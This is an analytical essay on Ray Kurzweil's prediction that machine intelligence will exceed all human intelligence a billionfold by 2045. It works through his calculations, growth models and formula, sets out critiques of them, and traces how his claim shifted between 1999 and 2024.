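# Kurzweil's 2045 singularity: the claim that machine intelligence will exceed all human intelligence a billionfold

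## What Kurzweil predicted for 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045. He used the term for a period of technological change so fast and deep that it would permanently transform human life. He wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". *A singularity q + a* (2005), his set of questions and answers about the book, gives the same date in the same words.

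Kurzweil uses "nonbiological intelligence" to mean intelligence that runs on machines, including machines joined to human brains. His prediction compares the computing capacity of one year's new hardware with that of all human brains in his own time, without implants. He estimated that those brains together perform 10^26 calculations per second, and he expected the computers made in 2045 to perform 10^35.

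Kurzweil came to forecasting through engineering. In 1968 he ran his own program, which matched high-school students to colleges, on an IBM machine that carried out a million instructions per second and cost $1,000 an hour to rent. He later invented systems for recognizing text and speech and for synthesizing music. His publisher, Penguin, lists him as a principal researcher at Google and a recipient of the US National Medal of Technology and Innovation. Kurzweil says most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so from the 1970s he charted how fast electronics improved in order to design for the parts that would exist when a product was ready. He got the 2045 date by extending such charts by four decades.

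### The units

Kurzweil measures computing capacity in calculations per second (cps). A calculation is a small step, such as adding or comparing two numbers, and a machine of 1,000 cps carries out a thousand of them every second. He does not give "calculation" a single definition. For the historical machines on his charts, he counted instructions, the individual commands in a program. For supercomputers, he counted floating-point operations, a standard kind of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Engineers today usually quote floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which can be compared with cps only roughly. This imprecision matters little when comparing two computers whose capacities differ by a factor of a billion. It matters more for a brain, which executes no instructions, so someone must decide what counts as a calculation in a brain before estimating its cps.

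Kurzweil adopted a figure of 10^16 calculations per second (cps) for one human brain. That number is a one followed by sixteen zeros, or ten quadrillion. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, so a billion is nine orders of magnitude. Kurzweil worked only to the nearest order of magnitude.

A quantity grows exponentially if its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is constant. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who watches for lily pads, which double in number every few days. When the pads cover less than one percent of the water, the owner leaves for a few weeks and returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. The pads had doubled seven times, a 128-fold increase. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. Kurzweil's 2045 figure is a billion times the total for all humanity, so reaching it from that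 total takes about thirty doublings. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the power of information technology was doubling about once a year.

Kurzweil charts price-performance, the computing capacity that a fixed sum buys after adjusting for inflation. He uses $1,000, roughly the price of a personal computer. The world's computing capacity grows both because each dollar buys more and because people spend more, and fixing the sum isolates the first cause. He gave an example from his own experience. In 1967 he used a multimillion-dollar IBM computer at MIT that ran 250,000 instructions per second, and in 2004 he used a $2,000 personal computer that ran two billion. The newer machine was 8,000 times faster and cost about a thousandth as much, so price-performance had improved eight-million-fold. It had doubled 23 times in 37 years, or once every 19 months. Kurzweil thought the true pace was faster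 because memory, disks and software had also improved.

### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

Most people know this kind of growth as Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later chairman of the chipmaker Intel, estimated in the mid-1960s that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip was doubling every year. In the mid-1970s he revised the doubling time to two years. Moore's law is an observation about how densely transistors are packed on chips. Price-performance can rise faster, since smaller transistors also switch faster and engineers find better ways to arrange them. It was also rising before chips existed. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil counts five technologies that each sustained the growth for a time: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected chips to reach their limit too, and three-dimensional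 molecular circuits to replace them.

He attributes the pattern to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of tools to build the next, so capability grows exponentially, and when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Better and cheaper computers also draw more money into computing, which shortens the doubling time and makes the growth double exponential. By Kurzweil's figures, price-performance took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by 2005.

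The 2045 date depends heavily on that shrinking doubling time. At one doubling a year, a billionfold rise takes thirty years. Kurzweil expected the computers built in a single year to match all human brains combined in the early 2030s and to exceed them a billionfold by the mid-2040s. That leaves at most fifteen years for thirty doublings, so computing power would have to double at least every six months on average.

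In the appendix to his book, Kurzweil puts the feedback into equations, where V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential: W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). If the resources N devoted to computing also grow exponentially, and dW/dt = c₂NV, then the exponent itself grows exponentially and the growth is double exponential. The mathematics is fine, but a doubter will question the assumption that twice the computing power yields new knowledge twice as fast, for which Kurzweil gives very little argument.

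Kurzweil grants that nobody can predict which company or design will win. He compares the overall trend to a gas, whose molecules move unpredictably while the gas as a whole follows simple laws. This comparison makes his forecast look better supported than it is. Physicists can derive the gas laws from the mechanics of molecules and test them repeatedly, whereas Kurzweil has one history of computing, about a century long, and a plausible story about why it went as it did.

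### Why "singularity"

Mathematicians use the word singularity for a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Physicists use it for the center of a black hole, where in theory density becomes infinite. Others applied the word to human history before Kurzweil, including the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge in the 1980s.

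Kurzweil borrows from physics the idea of an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole past which an outside observer cannot see. He expects machines to redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles until unenhanced human minds can no longer keep up with technical progress. The world beyond that point would be as hard for them to make out as the inside of a black hole. Kurzweil writes that "the growth rates will still be finite", and that the apparent rupture depends on the observer. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them, and they would presumably notice no rupture.

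Neither an exponential curve nor a doubly exponential one has a point at which it breaks, so the shape of the curve can't supply a date for the singularity. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but the place where an exponential curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. He took his date from the billionfold threshold, the point at which the new computing capacity made in one year reaches 10^35 cps.

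### Human-level AI and the merger with machines

Readers often confuse the 2045 date with two other forecasts by Kurzweil. One is about human-level AI. Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, judges question a hidden correspondent and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports that he also bet on the outcome, with 2029 as the deadline. Kurzweil thought that $1,000 would buy hardware with the capacity of one brain by around 2020. He expected the software to take about ten years longer, by which time $1,000 would buy the capacity of a thousand brains.

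Kurzweil expected the Singularity to come some fifteen years after machines reached human abilities. He suggested that a hundred people from a shopping mall, if asked to improve human intelligence, would not get far even with the design of the brain in front of them. A machine that passes the Turing test has only matched an average educated person, so it too would need time to acquire expert skills, and more time would pass before machines amounted to thousands or millions of fast-thinking engineers. He also did not date the Singularity to the early 2030s, when he expected a year's new computers to equal all human brains in computing power, because that state of computing "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence".

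Kurzweil also predicted that people would merge with their machines. He expected robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain's capillaries and connect neurons to computers, and he expected the machine part of human thinking to exceed the biological part in the 2030s. He calls human-level machines and the merger "just the precursor" of the Singularity. The merger matters to him because it lets him describe the billionfold increase as growth in human intelligence, within a civilization that stays human. These forecasts have to be checked separately, because his total for 2045 would be the same if nobody had an implant, and a machine could pass the Turing test even if the world's yearly output of computing never came near 10^35 cps.

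### What the billion compares

The factor of a billion is the ratio of two computing totals, 10^35 cps to 10^26 cps, but Kurzweil's prediction is about intelligence. In the passage that sets the date, he states how much computing capacity $1,000 will buy and then how much intelligence will be created per year, and he links the two only with the word "so".

Kurzweil is more careful elsewhere, writing that neither brain size nor computer capacity alone determines intelligence, though he thinks both enable it. AI Impacts quotes him as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". The group also finds it unclear why the disruption should wait until a year's computers exceed all human brains a billionfold, if they already match those brains in the early 2030s.

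Kurzweil's book contains a counterexample to treating total computation as a measure of intelligence. Kurzweil estimates that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state so often that they perform, in effect, about 10^42 calculations per second, which is ten million times the 2045 threshold. He replies that the rock does no useful work because its atoms are arranged more or less randomly. This is a good reply, but it implies that the amount of computation is related to intelligence only when the computation is already organized in the right way, which can't be determined from the number of calculations per second. This leaves open what it means for one total of computation to be a billion times another, and whether anyone can infer anything about intelligence from that ratio.

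## How the billionfold figure is calculated

Kurzweil's calculation multiplies a few round numbers. He estimates that one human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second (cps), based on programs that reproduce what small regions of the brain do. Multiplying that by 10^10 people gives 10^26 cps for all of humanity. Only about six billion people were alive when he wrote, so rounding up to ten billion raises the human total.

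Kurzweil estimates machine capacity by multiplying the computing capacity that $1,000 buys by the number of times the world spends $1,000 on computation in a year. He put the world's spending at more than $100 billion a year in 2005 and expected it to reach $1 trillion, or a billion times $1,000, by 2030, a forecast he considered conservative. He thought $1,000 would buy about 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, the capacity of ten human brains. A trillion dollars would then buy about 10^26 cps, so the computers made in one year would match the combined capacity of all human brains on Earth.

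Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second (cps) by the mid-2040s. He left spending at $1 trillion, which is a billion times $1,000 and would therefore buy 10^35 cps, the billionfold threshold.

Once $1,000 buys as much computation as all of humanity can do, the ratio of new machine computation to human computation is the world's computing budget for that year divided by $1,000, the price of a personal computer. This ratio is Kurzweil's billion. If he had assumed a budget of $10 trillion, he would have gotten a ten-billionfold increase for the same year. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, points out that he never explains why the milestone is a billionfold rather than a millionfold or a trillionfold. In the same chapter, Kurzweil also describes the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions,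 so the exact number does not seem to have mattered much to him.

AI Impacts reconstructs the argument in eight steps. The first five are the forecasts and multiplications above, the sixth is that machines have advantages over brains of equal capacity, and the last two place the singularity in the mid-2040s rather than the early 2030s. On this reading, Kurzweil gets the date by extrapolating hardware trends and then guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society.

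The sixth step of the argument has the most to do with intelligence. Kurzweil thinks a machine with the capacity of a brain would be more powerful than the brain, because it would combine human pattern recognition with an accurate memory and the ability to share skills. A person who learns French can pass it on to a friend only by teaching. Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* describes how his team spent years training one computer to recognize continuous speech, after which any other computer could load the trained patterns in seconds. If machines can copy what one of them has learned, each machine needn't repeat the schooling that takes up so much of human life. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on the exact number of calculations per second.

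His other reason is that machines will always run at peak capacity, whereas humanity makes poor use of its 10^26 cps. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate, a few pages earlier, that at least 99 percent of the computing capacity on the Internet goes unused. AI Impacts cautions more generally that machines can have some advantages over people without having an overall advantage.

In the early 2030s, the machines built in a year would add only as much intelligence as all of humanity has, which Kurzweil does not count as the Singularity. He reserves the term for a far larger change, which would require the price of computation to fall a billionfold in about fourteen years.

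### The growth model

In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil explains why he expects such growth. If the only feedback is between computing power per dollar (V) and knowledge (W), so that V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, growth is exponential with a fixed doubling time.

To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil brings in the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too: N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on the power of each machine and on how many machines people can afford, so dW/dt = c₂NV. Substituting for N and V gives

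dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

Dividing both sides by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)],

an exponential inside an exponential.

Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that computing power is only proportional to knowledge. He argues that power should rise faster than that because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. For example, a better kind of transistor, a better processor design and a faster algorithm each raise computing power by their own factor. This is a fair point about how much an innovation adds once someone has found it, but the next one may still be harder to find.

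Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, questions the assumption that resources, N, grow at a steady rate independent of knowledge, since knowledge of computing presumably makes the economy richer. If resources instead rise in proportion to knowledge, so that N = kW, then dW/dt = c₁c₂kW², and the solution, W = 1/[c₁c₂k(T − t)], becomes infinite at the finite time T. Sandberg argues that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources has essentially this effect. Kurzweil's model stays finite only because he leaves that feedback out, although his verbal account of accelerating returns includes the claim that success in computing attracts more money.

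In the appendix, Kurzweil rejects the solutions in which knowledge becomes infinite, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the historical data look doubly exponential to him. He also derives double exponential growth another way. He suggests that a network's value to each user grows only as the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its value to all users together grows as n log n. If knowledge, W, similarly grows at a rate proportional to W log W, its growth is doubly exponential. But Sandberg shows that a small change to this rate, squaring the logarithm, is enough to make the solution infinite again.

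None of this rules out rapid growth because, as Sandberg says, a model that runs to infinity can still describe the years before it breaks down. But the equations alone can't determine how rapid the growth would be. Small changes in an assumption nobody has measured turn steady exponential growth into double exponential growth, and double exponential growth into an explosion, so Kurzweil needed historical data to get a date.

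### The formula and the year 2049

The appendix condenses the data on twentieth-century calculators and computers into one formula, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

For 1900, the second exponent is zero, so S = 10^(6 − 11) = 10^−5, or roughly one calculation a day. For 2000, the second exponent is one, so S = 10^(20.4 − 11) = 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. Between 1900 and 2000, the doubling time falls from about four years to about fourteen months.

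The formula has the same mathematical form as the model with growing resources, so one can be checked against the other, though Kurzweil does not do this. In the formula, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 1.2 percent a year. Because the model's growth rate rises exactly as fast as resources do, the two agree only if spending on computing grew by about 1.2 percent a year. But Kurzweil forecasts that this spending will rise tenfold between 2005 and 2030, or nearly 10 percent a year. At that pace, the model's doubling time would halve every seven or eight years, whereas in Kurzweil's data it fell from three years to one over most of a century.

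If twentieth-century spending grew at roughly 10 percent a year, something must have held back most of the acceleration that the model predicts. The likely cause is that improvements became harder to find as the easy ones ran out. The equations in the appendix don't explain the curve, though it may still describe the past well enough.

The formula also gives a lower figure for 2045 than the chapter that sets the date. The exponent is 35.4 − 11 = 24.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.4 × 10^24 cps. A trillion dollars then buys 2.4 × 10^33 cps, which is 24 million times the all-humanity total. The claimed billion is about 41 times larger. The table gives the results for other years, with spending fixed at $1 trillion.

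| Year | Cps for $1,000 | Doubling time | New machines as a multiple of all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months | 1.1 |
| 2031 | 6.5 × 10^18 | 9.9 months | 65 |
| 2035 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 9.4 months | 2,000 |
| 2040 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 8.9 months | 190,000 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8.3 months | 24 million |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7.9 months | 1.4 billion |

The appendix states that $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps "around the year 2049". Kurzweil had printed the same formula and the same year in his 2001 essay, where he used a higher figure of 2 × 10^16 cps for one brain. (Doubling the figure delays the dates by less than a year.) Earlier in the chapter, he also writes that $1,000 of computing will exceed all human brains by 2050. The date becomes the mid-2040s only in the passage on the Singularity. He gives no new calculation for the change, and his endnote to the passage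 only repeats the multiplication.

The chapter also disagrees with the formula about the early 2030s, but here the chapter's figure is the lower one. It gives 10^17 cps for $1,000, a level the formula reaches around 2026 and exceeds some 65-fold by 2031. Because the chapter starts below the formula and ends above it, it needs computing power per dollar to double every six months or so. In the formula, computing power per dollar rises about 370,000-fold between 2031 and 2045, and the doubling time does not fall to six months until about 2072.

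### Special-purpose chips and idle computers

Kurzweil gives two reasons why $1,000 might buy more computation than the trend suggests. A chip built for one repetitive kind of calculation can be far cheaper to use than a general-purpose processor, and he thinks such chips could improve price-performance a thousandfold. He also hopes to use the idle capacity of computers on the Internet, which he thinks would add another factor of a hundred or a thousand. With these additions he raises his early-2030s figure from 10^17 to about 10^20 cps for $1,000. The formula falls short by a factor of only 41 in 2045, so either addition would seem more than enough to close the gap.

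Borrowing idle computers can't raise the total, however, because the 10^35 figure already counts every machine made in the year at full capacity. One buyer may well get a hundred times more computation for $1,000 by using other people's machines, but buyers can't all do this at once.

Special-purpose chips are a better answer, though Kurzweil has already counted part of their benefit. According to his 2001 essay, the figures for 2000 onward assume the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than calculation on an ordinary processor, particularly on electronics designed for it. As a result, the formula gives about 5 × 10^10 cps for $1,000 in 2005, some 25 times the actual figure in an endnote in the book, which is 2,000 million instructions per second, or 2 × 10^9. If the hundredfold saving is part of the thousandfold one, special-purpose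 chips can add only another factor of ten. That would raise the 2045 ratio to 240 million and bring the billionfold threshold forward to 2046.

Assuming annual spending of $10 trillion would also move the threshold to 2046. According to the appendix, the resources available for computation are "already about one trillion dollars per year", ten times the chapter's figure for the same period. If a trillion was right for 2005, $10 trillion is a reasonable guess for the 2040s. With both changes, the formula passes a billion in 2044. The chapter's assumption of flat spending after 2030 is odd in any case, since growing resources are what make the model's growth double exponential.

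Kurzweil may also have changed what he counted partway through. If $1,000 buys 10^20 cps in 2031, counting special chips and borrowed computers, then growth at the formula's pace gives nearly 4 × 10^25 by 2045, which is 10^26 to the nearest order of magnitude. But by that count, the new machines of 2031 would already exceed all human brains a thousandfold, and parity would have come years earlier. The calculation gives parity in the early 2030s and a billionfold excess in the mid-2040s only if the first figure leaves out the special chips and borrowed computers and the second includes them.

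None of this invalidates the forecast. Four years is a small discrepancy in a forty-year forecast, and Kurzweil never claimed more than order-of-magnitude accuracy for the quantities involved. His curve does not single out 2045, so the date is best read as "the 2040s, if the trend holds".

### A year's machines and a lifetime's brains

AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil compares a flow, the hardware manufactured in one year, with a stock, all the brains alive at one time. To compare machine and human capacity, he should have used all the computers in existence, or the computation they actually carry out. AI Impacts suspects that counting all existing computers would make little difference if hardware lasts only a few years. Letters from Prometheus agrees, because Kurzweil forecasts that capacity will be multiplying every year by the 2040s.

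Counting all the machines in existence instead of one year's production would raise the total by only a small factor. If production doubles every year, last year's machines amount to half of this year's, those from the year before to a quarter, and so on. All the older machines together at most equal the newest ones, so including them at most doubles the total. If production doubles every six months, they add only a third. Even if growth stopped and every computer lasted five years, the total would be just five times the yearly output. Counting all machines would also bring Kurzweil's threshold forward, since they would reach any given total before one year's production did.

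Measurements from the period when Kurzweil was writing are consistent with this. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had been growing by 58 percent a year. At that rate, about 2.3 × 10^18 of the 2007 capacity, more than a third, had been added in the previous year.

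This also allows a rough test of Kurzweil's method of multiplying spending by price-performance. If $1,000 bought 2 × 10^9 instructions per second in 2005 and price-performance doubled yearly, it bought 8 × 10^9 in 2007. At that rate, the chapter's $100 billion of spending would have bought 8 × 10^17 instructions per second that year, and the appendix's $1 trillion would have bought 8 × 10^18. The measured increase lies between the two, so the method gave an answer of about the right size. On Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 cps for a brain, and treating an instruction as one calculation, all those general-purpose computers had the capacity of about 640 people.

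Counting only the computation that machines carry out, rather than their full capacity, could matter more. If 99 percent of capacity sat idle in 2045, as Kurzweil believed it did on the Internet in 2005, machines would do a hundredth of the computation they were capable of. Under his formula, nearly five years of growth would make up the difference.

### How much an error would cost

Kurzweil argues that such errors hardly matter. If he has underestimated the computation needed to simulate a brain by a factor of a thousand, he writes, the Singularity will come about eight years later. A millionfold error would delay it by about fifteen years and a billionfold error by about twenty-one. In his endnotes, he reasons that a factor of a thousand is ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year but take only eight because the doubling time is shrinking. Each further factor of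 a thousand takes slightly less time.

Errors delay the date even less under his formula. If the first error raises the requirement from 10^26 to 10^29 cps for $1,000, the formula reaches it about six years after 2049. The delays are quite different if the doubling time stays constant. The last column uses a doubling time of eighteen months, equivalent to growth of 58 percent a year.

| Error in the estimate | Kurzweil's delay | Delay on his formula | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months |
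|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 8 years | 6 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| A millionfold | 15 years | 12 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| A billionfold | 21 years | 18 years | 30 years | 45 years |

Kurzweil's date depends little on his exact assumptions, which is the most persuasive part of his case and answers many objections. If critics are right that a brain does a hundred times more computation than he supposed, the date does not move very far, provided that growth continues as he expects. A threshold of a thousand or a million, instead of a billion, would also give a date before the middle of the century. With $1 trillion of spending, the formula puts new machines ahead of all human brains by a factor of a thousand in 2034, a million in 2042 and a billion in 2049.

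The forecast tolerates mistakes about how much computation is needed, but it is sensitive to mistakes about how fast computation grows. If price-performance had kept doubling every year from its actual 2005 level, without speeding up further, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy only about 22,000 times the all-humanity total, and the billionfold threshold would arrive around 2060. If it had doubled every eighteen months, the threshold would not arrive until the late 2080s. A change in the doubling time that looks minor over a few years can therefore move the date by decades, and when doubling is slower, every other error also shifts the date by more years.

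Measurements by Hilbert and López show how much the result depends on whether growth accelerates. Letters from Prometheus uses their data to calculate that world computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. If this acceleration continued, capacity would reach about 10^35 operations per second by the mid-2040s, in line with Kurzweil, although the newsletter questions whether two decades of data should be extrapolated so far. These multiples are much larger than the 25-fold rise that 58 percent annual growth produces over seven years, presumably because they include more than general-purpose computers. If general-purpose capacity kept growing by 58 percent a year from 2007, it would reach about 2 × 10^26 instructions per second in 2045. That is twice Kurzweil's total for all human brains, but the accelerating projection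 is several hundred million times higher.

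## How Kurzweil's own claim changed between 1999 and 2026

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), published six years before the book that set the 2045 date, Kurzweil predicted that around 2099 a penny's worth of computing would have a billion times the capacity of all humans on Earth. He has continued to predict a huge multiple, but has changed what it applies to. By the 2020s he was mostly talking about how much a human mind would grow.

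### Computers against all human brains

In 1999, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, twice the figure he used in 2005. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could perform about two billion such calculations per second. Kurzweil assumed that this capacity would double every year, so that a personal computer would match one brain by 2020. $1,000 would then buy the capacity of a million brains in 2040, a billion in 2050 and a trillion in 2060.

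On these figures, $1,000 buys the capacity of ten billion brains, Kurzweil's round number for the human population, in about 2053. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, as he assumed in 2005, the new machines built that year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The billionfold threshold therefore comes eight years later on his 1999 numbers than in his 2005 book.

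In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to match the human race around 2049. He had changed his mind since 1999 about whether growth was accelerating, although he quoted the same shrinking doubling times in both texts. In 1999 he suspected that the acceleration might be only apparent. Smaller transistors switch faster, and more of them fit on a chip. Early computers gained mainly from the faster switching, and designers learned only later to use the extra transistors to run several calculations at once. On that account, the doubling time shrank because designers added a second source of growth to the first, and it should stop shrinking once they exploit both fully. Kurzweil called a constant doubling time the more conservative assumption and used it throughout the 1999 forecast.

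Two years later he treated the acceleration as a law and built it into his formula. This made little difference to dates around 2050 but more to later ones. He now expected one cent of computing to match all of humanity around 2059, whereas his 1999 figures imply about 2069. The 2045 date depends on the acceleration continuing, but Kurzweil himself had offered a plausible explanation under which it would end.

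He also returned to a slower timetable after 2005. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote that $1,000 of computing would equal all human brains by 2055, give or take a year or two. At that price, a trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much, so the billionfold threshold would also fall in 2055. That is ten years later than the date in the book he refers readers to for the full argument. The article uses his 1999 estimate for the brain, so he may have reused old numbers.

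### From all of humanity to one enlarged mind

Kurzweil had described future intelligence as a multiple of a single mind's from early on, but without tying the figures to 2045. In the 2001 essay, he imagines scientists who become a million times more intelligent and think a million times faster, so that an hour brings a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so the faster thinking alone accounts for the century of progress. In the 2008 article, he writes of a human brain "enhanced a millionfold by neural implants" before the end of the century.

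Kurzweil has also used the billionfold figure for other comparisons. In a 2013 oral history for the Computer History Museum, he predicted that computers would become a billion times more powerful within 25 years. This prediction compares computers with earlier computers and involves no estimate of the brain.

By 2017 Kurzweil was applying the billionfold increase to people. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as saying that in 2045 "humans will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. "Our" could mean humanity's combined intelligence or each person's. The two readings give the same number if people share the machines equally, since 10^35 cps divided among 10^10 people is 10^25 cps each, the equivalent of a billion brains. Under either reading, the 2017 figure includes only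 computers that have become part of somebody's thinking, whereas his 2005 total counted every new computer, whoever used it and for whatever purpose.

Kurzweil gave a lower number in 2022, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* that by 2045 people would be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold". He described the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain where he locates thinking, as a pyramid of about 300 million modules with a fairly small top level. Engineers would connect computers to that top level in the 2030s. Tiny robots in the brain would carry the signals and would need little intelligence, because the additional thinking would happen on remote computers. People could then multiply their 300 million modules by ten, a hundred, a thousand and eventually a million.

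Kurzweil expected people to ask what the point of so many modules would be, and compared this to asking someone who has never heard music what music is worth. The analogy is fair in that people may be bad at imagining abilities they lack, but it gives no reason to think that a million times as many modules would make a person a million times more intelligent.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the merger of human and machine intelligence. He writes that people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gain "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". In 2005 he had already presented the Singularity as the culmination of this merger, but he dated it by the capacity of new machines. The timeline in his 1999 book includes only a "strong trend" toward a merger by 2099.

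Kurzweil's wording in 2024 is more careful than in the interviews. He writes that computational power will multiply by millions, and says only that this will expand intelligence and consciousness profoundly. On the book's jacket, his publisher dropped the distinction between computational power and intelligence and promised a millionfold enhancement of intelligence by 2045.

### What a personal millionfold adds up to

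The 2005 claim compares a year's output of machines with all human brains, while the 2024 claim compares one enlarged mind with the brain it started from. To compare the two claims, we have to assume how many people get the enlargement. If everyone does, and a brain runs at Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10^16 cps, a millionfold gain gives each person 10^22 cps. Ten billion such people together have 10^32 cps, which is a million times the all-humanity total but one-thousandth of the 10^35 cps needed for the billionfold threshold.

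The table repeats the calculation for other gains. Its last column gives the first year in which $1,000 buys one person's share, according to the formula in Kurzweil's appendix.

| Gain for each person | Cps for one person | Cps for ten billion people | Compared with 10^35 cps | $1,000 buys one person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10^19 | 10^29 | A million times less | 2032 |
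| A millionfold | 10^22 | 10^32 | A thousand times less | 2040 |
| Ten millionfold | 10^23 | 10^33 | A hundred times less | 2042 |
| A billionfold | 10^25 | 10^35 | Equal | 2047 |

If fewer people take part, the total gain falls in proportion. If one person in a hundred had a millionfold gain, humanity's total capacity would rise only about ten-thousandfold. A single person with that gain would have a ten-thousandth of the capacity of all present-day brains. Kurzweil could therefore be right about what a human mind can do in 2045 even if the world's total fell far short of his old threshold.

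The two claims can also both be true. If the machines built in 2045 perform 10^35 cps and people use a thousandth of that to extend their own minds, the average person gets a millionfold gain, while the other 99.9 percent of the new capacity runs separately. This is probably the most charitable reading of the change, and a sensible one, since there is no obvious reason for every computer to be part of somebody's mind. Kurzweil does not propose it, however, and in 2017 he still expected a billionfold gain from the merger itself.

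Another possibility is that he came closer to his own formula, which gives a ratio of 24 million for 2045 rather than a billion. "Many millions" describes that ratio well, but the match may be an accident, because he presents the later figure without a calculation.

He does not appear to have explained the change. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he repeats the 2045 date, cites the 2005 book for it, and writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", without mentioning that the multiple used to be a billion and referred to all of humanity. His evidence for being on schedule is a chart of price-performance. The chart is directly relevant to the 2005 claim, which was about hardware, but much less relevant to the 2024 claim, because chips can get cheaper without anyone being able to connect them to a neocortex.

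The newer claim is a far more modest forecast about computing. By Kurzweil's formula, the hardware for one person's millionfold gain would cost about four dollars in 2045, and the hardware for ten billion people about $42 billion, or 4 percent of the trillion-dollar budget. The difficulty is now in linking people's brains to computers. Unlike the 2005 total, the 2024 version fails if that can't be done, however cheap the computers become.

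The personal ratio is also harder to measure. Checking the 2005 claim would, in principle, mean adding up the capacity of the computers made in a year, while checking the newer one also requires deciding which computers belong to a person's mind. Kurzweil told Fridman that his smartphone already makes him much smarter than he would otherwise be. If a phone counts, then perhaps so do the data centers that answer its queries, and some people may already have a large multiple of their biological computing power without any link to the brain. If only a direct connection counts, the test must also specify how fast it has to be, since a remote machine with the capacity of a million brains adds little to a person who can exchange data with it only very slowly. Kurzweil accepts that speed matters, and says that the implants made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-interface company, lack the bandwidth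 his forecast needs.

### Kurzweil's statements since the 2024 book

In June 2024, the radio host Ira Flatow asked Kurzweil whether the Singularity might come before 2045. "I'm sticking with that prediction," Kurzweil replied in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He said that people would be able to think in the cloud as well as in their own brains, and that it would feel much as thinking does now. He did not say how many times greater intelligence would become, but he said that about a trillion calculations per second would be enough for what human beings can do, which is a ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure for a brain.

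Without the multiple, the date is hard to interpret. Kurzweil told both Fridman and Futurism (in the 2017 interview) that he expects people to connect the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s. If they do, only the amount of intelligence the connection adds can distinguish 2045 from, say, 2038. A forecast that people will think partly in the cloud by 2045 could come true as soon as the first good interface goes on sale.

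His emphasis was different in an interview for BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, where he described the Singularity as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". He had already written in 2001 that technological progress would "literally get out of our control" while civilization remained human, so the later description may not be a break with the idea of merging, though it sounds like one. He seems to mean that unenhanced people will lose control and that enhanced people will not miss it. It is strange that he leaves this unexplained, since many readers would regard a loss of control as the main danger.

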